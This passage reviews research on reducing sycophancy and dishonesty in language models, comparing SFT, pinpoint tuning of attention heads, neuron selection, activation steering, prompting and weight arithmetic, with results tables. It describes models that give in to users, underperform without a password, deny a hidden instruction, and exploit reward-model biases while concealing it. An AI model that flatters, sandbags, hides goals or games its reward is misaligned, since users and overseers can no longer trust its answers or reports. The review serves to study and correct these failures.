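The usual SFT baseline for sycophancy comes from *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023). They worked with PaLM, a family of Google models with 8 to 540 billion parameters, and Flan-PaLM, the same models after further training on a broad collection of instructions. That training had made sycophancy worse, and the smallest Flan-PaLM repeated the user's opinion 26.0% more often than the original PaLM on questions about politics, philosophy and language research that have no correct answer. Wei and colleagues suspect that the instruction data gave the model no way to distinguish a user's opinions from a user's instructions, so they fine-tuned it further on examples that draw this distinction.

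The examples come from 17 public datasets of labelled text. If a dataset labels the sentence "this movie is great" as positive, a program can turn it into a true claim (the sentence is positive) and a false one (it is not). The program then invents a user with a random name, age and university, has the user agree or disagree with the claim, and asks the model for its view. The training answer depends only on whether the claim is true. The invented users are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the model can't fit all the examples by always agreeing or always disagreeing with the user, and has to judge the claim itself.

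This works only if the model can judge the claim. When it can't, nothing in the prompt helps to predict the answer, so the model minimises its loss by giving each of the two options a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 nats on the deciding letter. A model trained on many such examples may learn to answer at random whenever a user states an opinion. Wei and colleagues therefore removed the users' opinions from 100,000 examples, tested each model on the claims alone, and deleted from that model's training set every example whose claim it had judged wrongly. They also mixed in ordinary instruction data, with one part for every five parts of the new examples. Training ran for 1,000 steps, which took about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model.

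On the questions without a correct answer, the trained models repeated the user's opinion 4.7% to 10.0% less often, even though the new examples contained no such questions. In another test, the user agreed with an obviously wrong sum, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before training, most models rejected these sums when asked neutrally but tended to accept them when the user did. Afterwards, all but the smallest model rejected nearly all of them. Scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning, did not fall.

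One of the 62-billion-parameter models needed the filter and behaved erratically on the false sums without it. The 8-billion-parameter model came to accept every false sum with or without the filter. Wei and colleagues think this model had mostly been guessing. A guess between two options is right half the time, so the filter would have kept about half of the claims that the model could not judge. Every sum in the test was false, so a model that had merely learned to contradict users would also pass. Wei and colleagues tried adding true sums, but the models could not reliably recognise these as true even when the user gave no opinion.

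### How path patching finds the attention heads

*From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used SFT on synthetic data as the baseline for a targeted method, supervised pinpoint tuning. The paper studied models that give a correct answer and then back down when the user writes "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama-2-13B-Chat answered 2,393 test questions correctly and then switched to a wrong answer on 1,941 (81%) of them.

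Pinpoint tuning trains only certain attention heads. An attention layer contains many heads that work in parallel, and each adds its own output to the vector that the layers pass along. Chen and colleagues looked for the heads behind the apologies with path patching, a technique from research on the inner workings of neural networks:

1. Write two prompts with the same question and answer. The reference prompt ends with the user's doubt, and the counterfactual prompt ends with "I do think that's right. Are you sure?"
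2. Run the model on both prompts and record the output of every head.
3. Run the model on the reference prompt again, but replace the output of one head with its output on the counterfactual prompt. Keep all the other heads at their reference outputs and let the MLP layers recompute.
4. Measure how much the model's preference for apologising has changed.
5. Average the change over many pairs of prompts, and repeat the procedure for every head.

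The measure of preference compares the first words of two possible replies:

$$F = \frac{y_{\text{Apologies}}}{y_{\text{Apologies}} + y_{\text{Yes}}}, \qquad s = \frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{original}}}{F_{\text{original}}},$$

where $y$ is the model's score for a word and $s$ is the importance of the head. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the scores are 9 for "Apologies" and 1 for "Yes", and that patching a head changes them to 8 and 2. Then $F$ falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and $s$ is −0.11, so the head had been pushing the model towards an apology.

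In Llama-2-13B, the most influential head changed $F$ by 5.1%, and only about 4% of the heads had a noteworthy effect. To check the ranking, Chen and colleagues disabled the heads one by one, starting with the most influential, by replacing each head's output with its average over the counterfactual prompts. The model's apology rate fell from 100% to 18% without training, and its accuracy after the challenge rose from 30% to at least 40%.

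A head that works mainly by influencing later heads can get a low score in this ranking, because the procedure holds all the other heads fixed. Path patching also identifies the heads that produce apologies in the original model, but training might also be able to prevent apologies through other heads.

### Pinpoint tuning against full fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues trained the top 64 heads of Llama-2-13B with the ordinary SFT loss and froze everything else. These heads contain 168 million weights, and training them was about three times as fast as full fine-tuning. The researchers chose 32 heads for models with about 7 billion parameters and 192 for those with about 70 billion.

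Both methods used the same pool of 20,000 questions from each of four datasets, set in short conversations. In some conversations, the assistant gives the correct answer, the user doubts it, and the assistant explains the answer and stands by it. In others, the assistant gives a wrong answer, the user expresses the same doubt, and the assistant explains the correct answer and apologises. The second kind keeps the model from learning to stand by its answer whether or not it is correct. GPT-4 paraphrased the users' doubts and the assistant's replies to make them more varied. Qwen-72B supplied explanations and wrong answers where the datasets had none.

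The table gives results for three of the seven models. Truthfulness is the percentage of initially correct answers that the model keeps after the challenge. StrategyQA tests reasoning, GSM8K school mathematics and HumanEval programming. Chen and colleagues measured the KL divergence on 1,000 passages of web text, so here it indicates side effects.

| Model | Training | Truthfulness | StrategyQA | GSM8K | HumanEval | KL |
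|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | None | 18.89 | 64.24 | 33.89 | 23.17 | – |
| Llama-2-13B | Full fine-tuning | 84.06 | 60.92 | 25.32 | 18.29 | 0.0476 |
| Llama-2-13B | Pinpoint tuning | 86.72 | 65.33 | 35.48 | 20.73 | 0.0026 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 63.58 | 65.76 | 42.61 | 29.27 | – |
| Mistral-7B | Full fine-tuning | 78.45 | 8.21 | 32.45 | 20.12 | 0.1046 |
| Mistral-7B | Pinpoint tuning | 84.69 | 66.72 | 43.75 | 35.98 | 0.0008 |
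| Qwen-14B | None | 43.41 | 74.80 | 61.03 | 41.46 | – |
| Qwen-14B | Full fine-tuning | 81.32 | 75.23 | 60.88 | 46.34 | 0.0011 |
| Qwen-14B | Pinpoint tuning | 86.46 | 75.37 | 59.67 | 45.13 | 0.0007 |

On Llama-2-13B, the two methods raised truthfulness by similar amounts, but full fine-tuning lowered the model's mathematics score by a quarter and moved it about 18 times as far from the original model. The worst damage was to Mistral-7B, whose StrategyQA score fell from 65.76% to 8.21%. StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 8% therefore suggests that the tuned model mostly failed to answer in the expected form, and isn't good evidence that it could no longer reason.

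The truthfulness score also misses some of the harm, because it counts only questions that the model first answered correctly. Before any challenge, the original Llama-2-13B answered 48.96% of the test questions correctly, compared with 34.27% after full fine-tuning and 46.99% after pinpoint tuning. The fully tuned model kept most of its correct answers when challenged, but it started with fewer, so its accuracy after the challenge was 32.12%, hardly better than the original model's 30.34%. The pinpoint-tuned model's was 47.55%.

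Part of the fall may come from conversations where the assistant first gives a wrong answer. If the loss covered that answer as well as the correction, the training would have taught the model to make mistakes. Pinpoint tuning largely avoided the problem on the same data, which counts in its favour, but masking the first answer out of the loss might have prevented it in full fine-tuning too.

### How much the choice of heads contributed

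The comparison with full fine-tuning changes both which weights the method trains and how far the model can move. Chen and colleagues ran several controls on Llama-2-13B that help separate these two factors. In this table, confidence is the percentage of correct answers for which the model does not admit to a mistake when challenged.

| Training | Confidence | Truthfulness | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
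| Full fine-tuning | 61.55 | 84.06 | 25.32 |
| Pinpoint tuning, 64 selected heads | 71.92 | 86.72 | 35.48 |
| 64 random heads, average of five draws | 60.11 | 74.05 | – |
| LoRA on the whole network | 70.04 | 79.66 | 37.91 |
| LoRA on the selected heads | 86.33 | 86.21 | 36.92 |

LoRA, which applies a low-rank correction to the whole network, scored higher on GSM8K than the original model's 33.89%. A method can therefore preserve mathematical ability without finding the responsible heads. LoRA was 7 percentage points behind pinpoint tuning in truthfulness, so the choice of heads did help to reduce sycophancy, but pinpoint tuning has no advantage in general ability over this stronger SFT baseline.

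Training 64 randomly chosen heads also raised truthfulness, from 18.89% to 74.05% on average, which is 81% of the gain from training the selected heads. The selected heads were still better, by 2.7 standard deviations in truthfulness and 1.6 in confidence, so choosing heads by path patching helped. After random heads were trained, the model's accuracy before the challenge was 49.49%, which suggests that the training did little harm, although Chen and colleagues give no GSM8K score for random heads.

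Chen and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from another control, DARE, which takes the fully tuned model, discards a random 98.71% of the changes to its weights, and scales up the rest. The GSM8K score stayed low, at 26.91%, which they take to show that one has to identify the relevant modules first. However, DARE scales up the remaining changes to reproduce the overall effect of the training, so it is likely to reproduce the damage too. The run with random heads is a better test of whether the choice of weights to train matters.

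Another doubt is that the full fine-tuning runs used different learning rates. Chen and colleagues used a peak rate of 0.000005 for Llama-2 and Mistral, but only 0.0000005 for the Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. At the lower rate, full fine-tuning left general ability almost intact, and on GSM8K it did slightly less harm than pinpoint tuning. Chen and colleagues suggest that Qwen's original training made it robust, but the learning rate is at least as plausible a cause. The data may also have contributed, since a Qwen model wrote part of it and SFT tends to change a model less when the answers resemble its own. Separating these explanations would require running Llama-2 at the lower rate.

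Chen and colleagues used a sweep to choose the settings for both pinpoint tuning and the baseline, full fine-tuning. But a sweep that selects for low sycophancy or low training loss may not find the settings that best preserve mathematical ability. The methods also trained for different lengths of time. On Llama-2-13B, full fine-tuning ran for 120 steps and pinpoint tuning for 240, both with batches of 32, so they used 3,840 and 7,680 examples respectively. More steps might have made the fully tuned model less sycophantic, but they might also have damaged it further.

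Full fine-tuning damaged some abilities more than others. Llama-2-13B scored 52.41% on MMLU before full fine-tuning and 52.36% after, and it lost about 2 points on CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice test. The losses were larger in mathematics and programming, where a model has to write out a solution, so full fine-tuning may have disturbed the way the model writes text more than its knowledge.

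Finally, neither method reduced other kinds of sycophancy much. Chen and colleagues tested Llama-2-13B on the questions about politics, philosophy and language research that Wei and colleagues had used. The model matched the user's view in 83.46% of cases before training, 80.73% after full fine-tuning and 81.29% after pinpoint tuning. The main test was much easier because most of its questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, and the training data contained the same user challenge. So both methods mainly taught the model to respond to one kind of challenge.

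### Selecting single neurons

Pinpoint tuning leaves the MLP layers frozen. When Chen and colleagues also trained the most influential MLP layer, accuracy before the challenge fell from 46.99% to 43.58%. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, instead trained only a small share of the MLP weights and left everything else frozen. They used Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

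They selected the weights using a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. O'Brien and colleagues recorded the features for sycophantic and honest answers and trained a linear probe to distinguish the two. The probe combined nine layers of the smaller model and eleven of the larger one, because a concept may be spread over several layers. The autoencoder's decoder then converted the probe's weights into scores for the positions of the vector that enters each MLP layer. O'Brien and colleagues call these positions neurons and kept those with the largest scores, about 3% of the total.

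During training, they used gradient masking to freeze all the other weights. Leaving aside the optimiser's own adjustments, each step computes

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,(M \odot \nabla_W L),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the mask $M$ is 1 for weights attached to a selected neuron and 0 for the rest. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, so a zero in the mask cancels the update. The loss $L$ was the SFT loss plus two further terms, one of which penalises KL divergence from the original model.

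O'Brien and colleagues also reran pinpoint tuning and the synthetic-data method. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model preferred the sycophantic answer, so lower is better.

| Model | Training | Language research | Politics | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 91.26 | 50.22 | 90.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Synthetic data | 49.25 | 49.14 | 79.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Pinpoint tuning | 89.81 | 50.12 | 90.41 |
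| Gemma-2-2B | Selected neurons | 50.00 | 79.60 | 50.15 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 98.59 | 74.20 | 98.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Synthetic data | 98.60 | 74.59 | 98.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Pinpoint tuning | 98.69 | 73.95 | 99.34 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Selected neurons | 83.36 | 86.13 | 60.81 |

The neuron method greatly reduced sycophancy on language research and philosophy but increased it on politics in both models. O'Brien and colleagues list the political questions among the improvements, but their own figures contradict this. The scores close to 50% are also hard to interpret, because a model choosing between two answers might score 50% if its answers no longer depended on the user's opinion or if they no longer depended on the question. On Syco-Bench, a set of four other tests, both models mirrored the user's position less after the training but became more accepting of delusional statements.

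O'Brien and colleagues justify their method by the side effects of broad fine-tuning, but every benchmark they report measures sycophancy. They report no tests of mathematics, programming or general knowledge, so their results don't show whether the neuron method avoids those side effects. They warn that it is easy to train a few neurons too much and cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities learned earlier.

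The baselines are weak too. O'Brien and colleagues trained the selected neurons on their own data, made by having Google's Gemini answer questions with and without a false belief in the prompt. They did not run plain SFT on that data, so the gains could come mostly from the examples or the KL penalty rather than the choice of neurons. Selecting neurons with a simpler probe, which reads the raw activations without an autoencoder, gave broadly similar results on these questions. On the 9-billion-parameter model, neither of the rerun methods moved any score in the table by more than 0.7 points. Such small changes suggest that the training was too weak or the data matched the test poorly, and they are weak evidence of what the two methods can achieve.

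### Pinpoint tuning and SFT beside reinforcement learning

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, provide a more informative rerun of the comparison between SFT and pinpoint tuning. They had no stake in which of the two did better, since their own method is a form of reinforcement learning. It uses GRPO with a reward based on the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004 for surveys in which nobody can check the answers. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the others will respond. An answer scores higher if it is more common than the respondents predicted.

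In this case, the respondents are 64 answers that the model samples to the same true-or-false question. An answer $k$ with prediction $y$ earns

$$r = \log\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \sum_j \bar{x}_j \log\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j},$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the share of the group that gave answer $j$ and $\bar{y}_j$ is the geometric mean of the group's predictions for it. The first term rewards surprisingly common answers and the second rewards accurate predictions.

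Suppose a user insists a false statement is true, and 48 of the 64 sampled answers agree. If every answer came with a prediction of 85% agreement, "true" would get ln(0.75/0.85), or −0.13, from the first term, and "false" would get ln(0.25/0.15), or 0.51. The second term is the same for all the answers, so GRPO would make "false" more likely. If the predictions were all 65%, "true" would get 0.14 and "false" −0.34, and the training would make the model more sycophantic. The method therefore depends on good predictions. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in large groups and under their assumptions about how the model answers, a sycophantic answer gets a lower average reward than an honest one once the predictions are accurate.

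They compared the methods on SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, using 800 questions for training and 100 for testing. Their sycophancy score is the percentage of answers that change when the user states an opinion. Before training, the score was 23% with the standard prompt, which asks only for an answer. The truth-serum prompt also asks what percentage of people would answer "true". The synthetic-data and pinpoint runs used the standard prompt for training, and the truth-serum run used the truth-serum prompt. The table also includes SMART, which trains a model on reasoning paths found by a search, and GRPO with a reward for correct answers. The accuracy columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on questions where the user states an opinion.

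| Method | Sycophancy, standard prompt | Accuracy | Sycophancy, truth-serum prompt | Accuracy | Computation ($10^{17}$ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic-data SFT | 1% | +22 | 2% | +22 | 0.11 |
| Pinpoint tuning | 3% | +19 | 19% | −12 | 0.11 |
| SMART | 17% | 0 | 16% | +14 | 1.10 (second stage only) |
| GRPO, correct answers | 5% | +17 | 2% | +22 | 6.85 |
| GRPO, truth serum | 4% | +13 | 7% | +20 | 9.37 |

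SFT had the lowest sycophancy under the standard prompt and tied for the lowest under the truth-serum prompt, at about one-eightieth of the cost of the truth serum. With 100 test questions and one run per method, the differences between 1% and 5% are too small to rank the methods. Pinpoint tuning's loss of accuracy under the truth-serum prompt is harder to attribute to chance, at 12 points when the user stated an opinion and 15 when the user did not. Mytsyk and colleagues attribute this loss to training only 32 heads on a single prompt format. SFT was trained on the same format but did not lose accuracy under the truth-serum prompt.

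All the methods in this experiment used LoRA, so it didn't test the full fine-tuning that damaged Llama-2 and Mistral. It also didn't test general capability beyond accuracy on the same kind of question. Still, the result is consistent with the earlier LoRA control, and the case for selecting heads is much weaker when the SFT baseline uses LoRA.

The experiment also showed a flaw in the sycophancy score. A model that gives the same answer to every question never changes its answer, so it gets 0%, the best possible score. Two of the reinforcement-learning runs collapsed in this way, which was detectable only from their accuracy of about 50%.

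The truth serum's main advantage is that it needs no correct answers, whereas SFT and pinpoint tuning both trained on them. On the same true-or-false questions, though, it changed sycophancy only slightly in three of the five models Mytsyk and colleagues tried. It also rewards answers that match a model's existing beliefs, so the training will preserve any beliefs that are wrong. SFT on correct answers can fix both the wrong beliefs and the sycophancy.

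## Steering and prompting compared with fine-tuning

Unlike fine-tuning, including pinpoint tuning, prompting and activation steering leave the model's weights unchanged, so they are quicker to try and easier to undo. In the two broadest comparisons, however, simple steering controlled models less well than prompting or SFT, and prompting a model after SFT reduced dishonesty the most. Steering vectors look more promising when developers write them into the weights or use them during training, but the experiments on these methods did not compare them with ordinary SFT repair.

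### How steering works

When a model's answers show a behaviour such as sycophancy, its activations tend to shift in a consistent direction. A steering vector is an estimate of that direction, and the simplest way to get one is to take a difference in means. Researchers run the model on examples that show the behaviour ($H^+$) and examples that don't ($H^-$), record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

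$$v = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h\in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h\in H^-} h.$$

As a simple example, suppose a model's activations are just three numbers. Two sycophantic answers give (4, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 2), and two honest answers give (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 2). The averages are (3, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1), and $v$ is the difference between them, (2, 0, 0). The third number cancels out because it varies in the same way in both groups.

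While the model runs, steering adds $\alpha v$ to each activation $h$ at the chosen layer. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it.

The strength $\alpha$ is hard to set because the later layers were trained on the model's ordinary activations. A small $\alpha$ may leave the behaviour in place, and a large one gives those layers inputs unlike any in training. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that stronger steering made answers less relevant to the user's instruction with every steering method tested. At the earlier layers tested, too much strength also made the intended concept appear less.

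A steering vector can also shift behaviour in the unintended direction. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* that this happens on many inputs with vectors built the standard way. Such a vector is an average over examples, so it isn't guaranteed to have the right effect on each new prompt.

Steering also has far fewer adjustable values than SFT. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, a steering vector has 4,096 adjustable values, a sixteenth as many as a rank-8 LoRA correction to one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. A layer outputs $x + F(x)$, where $x$ is its input and $F(x)$ is a term it computes with its weights. According to *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), fine-tuning changes only $F$, while steering after the layer acts on the whole sum. In that paper, training both together did better than training either alone.

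### AxBench: making a model mention a concept

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare control methods on the same data. They used two layers from each of two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and took 500 concepts for each layer from a public list of sparse-autoencoder features. The aim is to make the model include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answer to an unrelated instruction.

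Each concept had 144 training examples. Half were answers by GPT-4o-mini that included the concept, and half were ordinary answers by the model under test. Difference in means needs both halves, while the fine-tuning methods used only the 72 answers that included the concept. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept.

A language model then scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), relevance to the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

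$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is zero if any of the three scores is zero. A method therefore gets no credit for fluent text without the concept, or for gibberish full of it.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
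| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Prompting does not act at a particular layer, but its scores still differ between columns because each layer has its own list of concepts. LoReFT and ReFT-r1 also change activations, but they learn how by training on the language-modelling loss. Their scores suggest that difference in means does badly mainly because of how it finds the vector, since changing activations can work about as well as changing weights.

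The gap between fine-tuning and simple steering is convincing because the set-up favoured steering. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on half of the test instructions, and reported its score on the other half. They made no such adjustment for prompting or fine-tuning. They also invented ReFT-r1, so they had no obvious reason to favour the baselines that beat it. The result for full fine-tuning is less certain, because they ran it only on the smaller model and the first 20 concepts.

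Wu and colleagues acknowledge that sparse autoencoders may have scored low partly because their features were poorly labelled. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used a supervised procedure to select and label the features, and came close to the LoRA score.

AxBench tests how well methods steer models towards concepts, so it provides little direct evidence about removing misconduct. Prompting has a natural advantage in this test because a chat model will normally mention a bridge if asked to, whereas a model that deceives its users may continue even when told to be honest. AxBench also shows that recognising a concept is easier than controlling it. The difference in means was the best method on average for detecting whether a text contained a concept, but it steered poorly.

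### A test on dishonest models

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test at Anthropic, which compared SFT, prompting and steering on five kinds of dishonesty in Claude models.

| Setting | Model | Dishonest behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Harm pressure | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Chooses wrong answers when the user implies a harmful purpose |
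| MASK | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Lies about a fact when its assigned role creates pressure to lie |
| Password lock | Claude Sonnet 3.7, fine-tuned | Solves mathematics problems badly unless the prompt contains a password |
| Secret constraint | Claude Sonnet 3.7, fine-tuned | Follows an encrypted instruction and denies knowing about it |
| Hidden goal | Claude Haiku 3.5, fine-tuned | Exploits biases in the models that score its answers and conceals this |

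The researchers did not allow any method to use examples from these settings. They reasoned that honesty matters most when nobody can check the answer, and that in those cases nobody can write correct training answers either. SFT therefore had to generalise from other data, which is harder than the usual task of an SFT baseline.

For that data, Wang and colleagues generated about 10,000 system prompts that told a model to deceive users, for example by playing down dangerous faults in a car. In half of the examples, a user asks the model whether it has deceptive goals and it admits them, and in the rest, it has already misled the user and confesses when questioned. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote the honest answers under an extra instruction to be truthful, so in four of the five settings the answers came from the model the researchers were trying to fix or the model it was based on.

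The prompts ranged from a simple statement that the assistant is completely honest to a set of 128 worked examples. For steering, the researchers used a single pair of conversations, one ending in a confession and the other in a denial. They took the difference between the two conversations' activations at the last token in a middle layer and tried a few steering strengths between 1 and 2.

Averaged over the five settings, the models were honest 27% of the time before any intervention. The best version of SFT raised this to 52%, and adding an honesty prompt after SFT raised it to 65%. Steering also increased honesty, but by less than simple prompting or SFT. It made the models worse at lie detection, in which they judged whether their own statements were true. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, steered models scored 0.54, compared with 0.82 for the original models.

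SFT helped most where prompting was weakest. The model with the hidden goal was honest in 36% of cases after SFT but only 10% with prompting alone. The best combination reached about 80% or more on harm pressure, MASK and the secret constraint. On the password-locked model, it recovered 58% of the performance that the password unlocks.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned on computer code, ordinary instructions and web text to test whether extra training of any kind would erase the dishonesty that earlier fine-tuning had put into three of the models. The honesty data worked clearly better, so its content mattered. Some of the gain may still come from similarity to the tests, because the confessions of deceptive system prompts in the honesty data resemble the MASK questions.

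The experiment supports SFT more strongly than it counts against steering. The SFT run had thousands of examples, whereas the steering vector came from one pair. Anthropic already used similar fine-tuning in its own models, so the researchers had more experience with it. They warn that steering might do better with dedicated work. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), from which Wang and colleagues took one of their settings, interventions on a model's internal representations did improve honesty.

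It is also not certain that models trained to lie know they are lying. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving argue that many such models cannot be shown to believe the opposite of what they say. Wang and colleagues regard the password-locked model as their least clear case for this reason. Marks and Nanda (2026) instead studied Qwen3 models, which often give false answers on subjects censored in China but occasionally answer correctly.

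### Weight arithmetic

Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger proposed in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025) to apply the idea of a contrast to the weights. The method takes two fine-tuning runs from the same starting model, one on answers that show the behaviour and one on answers that show its opposite. If these runs end with weights $\theta^+$ and $\theta^-$, the edited model has weights

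$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta^+ - \theta^-),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original model and a negative $\alpha$ suppresses the behaviour. Plain SFT would simply keep $\theta^-$. The subtraction should remove changes that both runs share, such as a new style of writing. It costs a second training run and requires examples of the bad behaviour as well as the good.

Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) independently tested weight arithmetic against activation steering in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*. They also tested two related methods. The first uses an ordinary task vector, made by subtracting the original weights from those of a single model fine-tuned to show the behaviour. The second, their own, converts a steering vector directly into an edit of the weights, without fine-tuning.

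The table gives sycophancy scores from 0 to 100, as judged by a language model, when the prompt encourages sycophancy.

| Model | Method | Sycophancy | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 92.06 | 68.26 | 77.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Activation steering | 53.65 | 68.06 | 76.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Task vector | 32.29 | 66.96 | 76.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Weight arithmetic | 24.91 | 68.01 | 77.63 |
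| Llama-3.1-8B | Training-free edit | 14.62 | 68.42 | 77.03 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 64.72 | 71.83 | 78.54 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Activation steering | 10.88 | 71.48 | 75.59 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Task vector | 10.48 | 71.73 | 79.76 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Weight arithmetic | 5.79 | 71.41 | 80.43 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Training-free edit | 3.14 | 71.68 | 78.70 |

Weight arithmetic reduced sycophancy more than activation steering did in both models, without harming their performance in mathematics. But when Perin and colleagues used it to suppress hallucination in Llama, the model's GSM8K score fell from 77.10% to 0.30%. They had chosen the strength of each method by how well it amplified the trait, then reversed the sign to suppress it. A strength chosen for suppression might have avoided this drop.

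Perin and colleagues did not test plain SFT on honest answers, so their experiment cannot show that weight arithmetic works better. The sycophancy scores also overstate how far the change generalises. On multiple-choice questions about language research, philosophy and politics, the training-free edit lowered Llama's sycophancy by only 3 to 8 percentage points. Full fine-tuning and pinpoint tuning also generalised poorly to questions of this kind.

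Weight arithmetic can also change a model's responses to requests it was not meant to affect. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) used it to make models refuse harmful requests and compared it with an edit confined to a small part of the network. At matched refusal rates on harmful requests, weight arithmetic almost always caused more refusals of harmless ones, though this comparison comes from the paper that introduced the competing method.

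Later fine-tuning can weaken a steering effect that has been built into the weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) found that further training reversed only 0.4% of such an edit on average, and never more than 2%, even when much of the old behaviour had returned. The training had evidently restored the behaviour through other changes to the weights, so an edit that is still in the weights may no longer work.

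### Using a persona vector during training

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced the term in *Persona Vectors* (2025) and proposed using these vectors to stop a model from picking up a bad trait from its fine-tuning data. In this technique, called preventative steering, developers counterintuitively steer the model towards the bad trait during fine-tuning and remove the vector afterwards.

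The gradient explains much of why this works. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on answers from an "evil" character. Training on these answers normally pushes the model's activations further in the evil direction, because that makes those answers more likely. With the vector added, the activations are already far in that direction, so the push reverses. The model learns to compensate for the vector and continues to do so after the developers remove it. Grant and colleagues found that this change in the gradient affects how much of the trait the model learns but does not fully explain the protection.

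The model scored 91.7 out of 100 for evil after ordinary fine-tuning on the most extreme data, and 33.3 when the vector was applied during fine-tuning, a method called preventative steering. On milder data, the scores were 34.3 and 1.3. A random vector of the same length gave almost no protection, so the effect depends on the vector's direction. Preventative steering also reduced the trait in models that already had it.

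The protection can interfere with learning that developers want. Grant and colleagues tested this with a version of the evil data written entirely in capital letters. Without protection, 99.4% of the model's text was in capitals after training. At the strength used in the main comparison, this fell to 50.8%. Stronger settings blocked nearly all of the evil trait but also blocked the capitals. The two traits were unusually hard to separate because the data always combined them, but real fine-tuning data can also mix useful and harmful patterns.

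Preventative steering modifies SFT for cases where the training data may be bad. Its benefit is less clear when the data is good. Wang and colleagues trained on their honesty examples while steering towards dishonesty, hoping the model would compensate by becoming especially honest, but the result did not beat prompting. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) points out that Chen, Arditi and colleagues did not test whether their method weakens refusals.

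### Side effects of steering

That omission matters because steering towards a desirable trait can make a model less safe. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, steered three models towards corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or modification. They measured the average probability each model gave to the corrigible one of two answers, and how often it complied with 1,073 harmful requests. All figures are percentages.

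| Model | Steering | Corrigible answer | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | None | 77.11 | 11.44 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Standard | 80.31 | 45.85 |
| Gemma-3-4B | With replacement layer | 79.53 | 14.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 76.71 | 17.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Standard | 83.15 | 25.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With replacement layer | 82.23 | 14.41 |
| Gemma-3-12B | None | 73.15 | 10.92 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 81.46 | 32.77 |
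| Gemma-3-12B | With replacement layer | 84.13 | 12.29 |

Standard steering made Gemma-3-4B only slightly more corrigible but quadrupled its compliance with harmful requests. Yu and colleagues suggest that the same activations affect several behaviours, so steering one also changes the others. They used only one steering strength, and a weaker one might have had smaller side effects.

Their remedy replaces one of the model's MLP layers with a transcoder, a wider network in which only a few features are active at a time. They train the transcoder with three aims:

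- steering should still make the model more corrigible
- steering should barely change its answers to harmful requests, as measured by KL divergence from the original model
- without steering, the model should behave as it did before

Yu and colleagues then freeze the transcoder and fit an ordinary steering vector to its features. This removed most of the added compliance in both Gemma models and brought Llama's compliance below its original rate, even though the test requests came from datasets they had not used in training. However, the method requires training a large layer and having examples of the behaviour to protect. This removes much of steering's appeal, because a developer with those resources could run SFT instead.

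### When each method is the better choice

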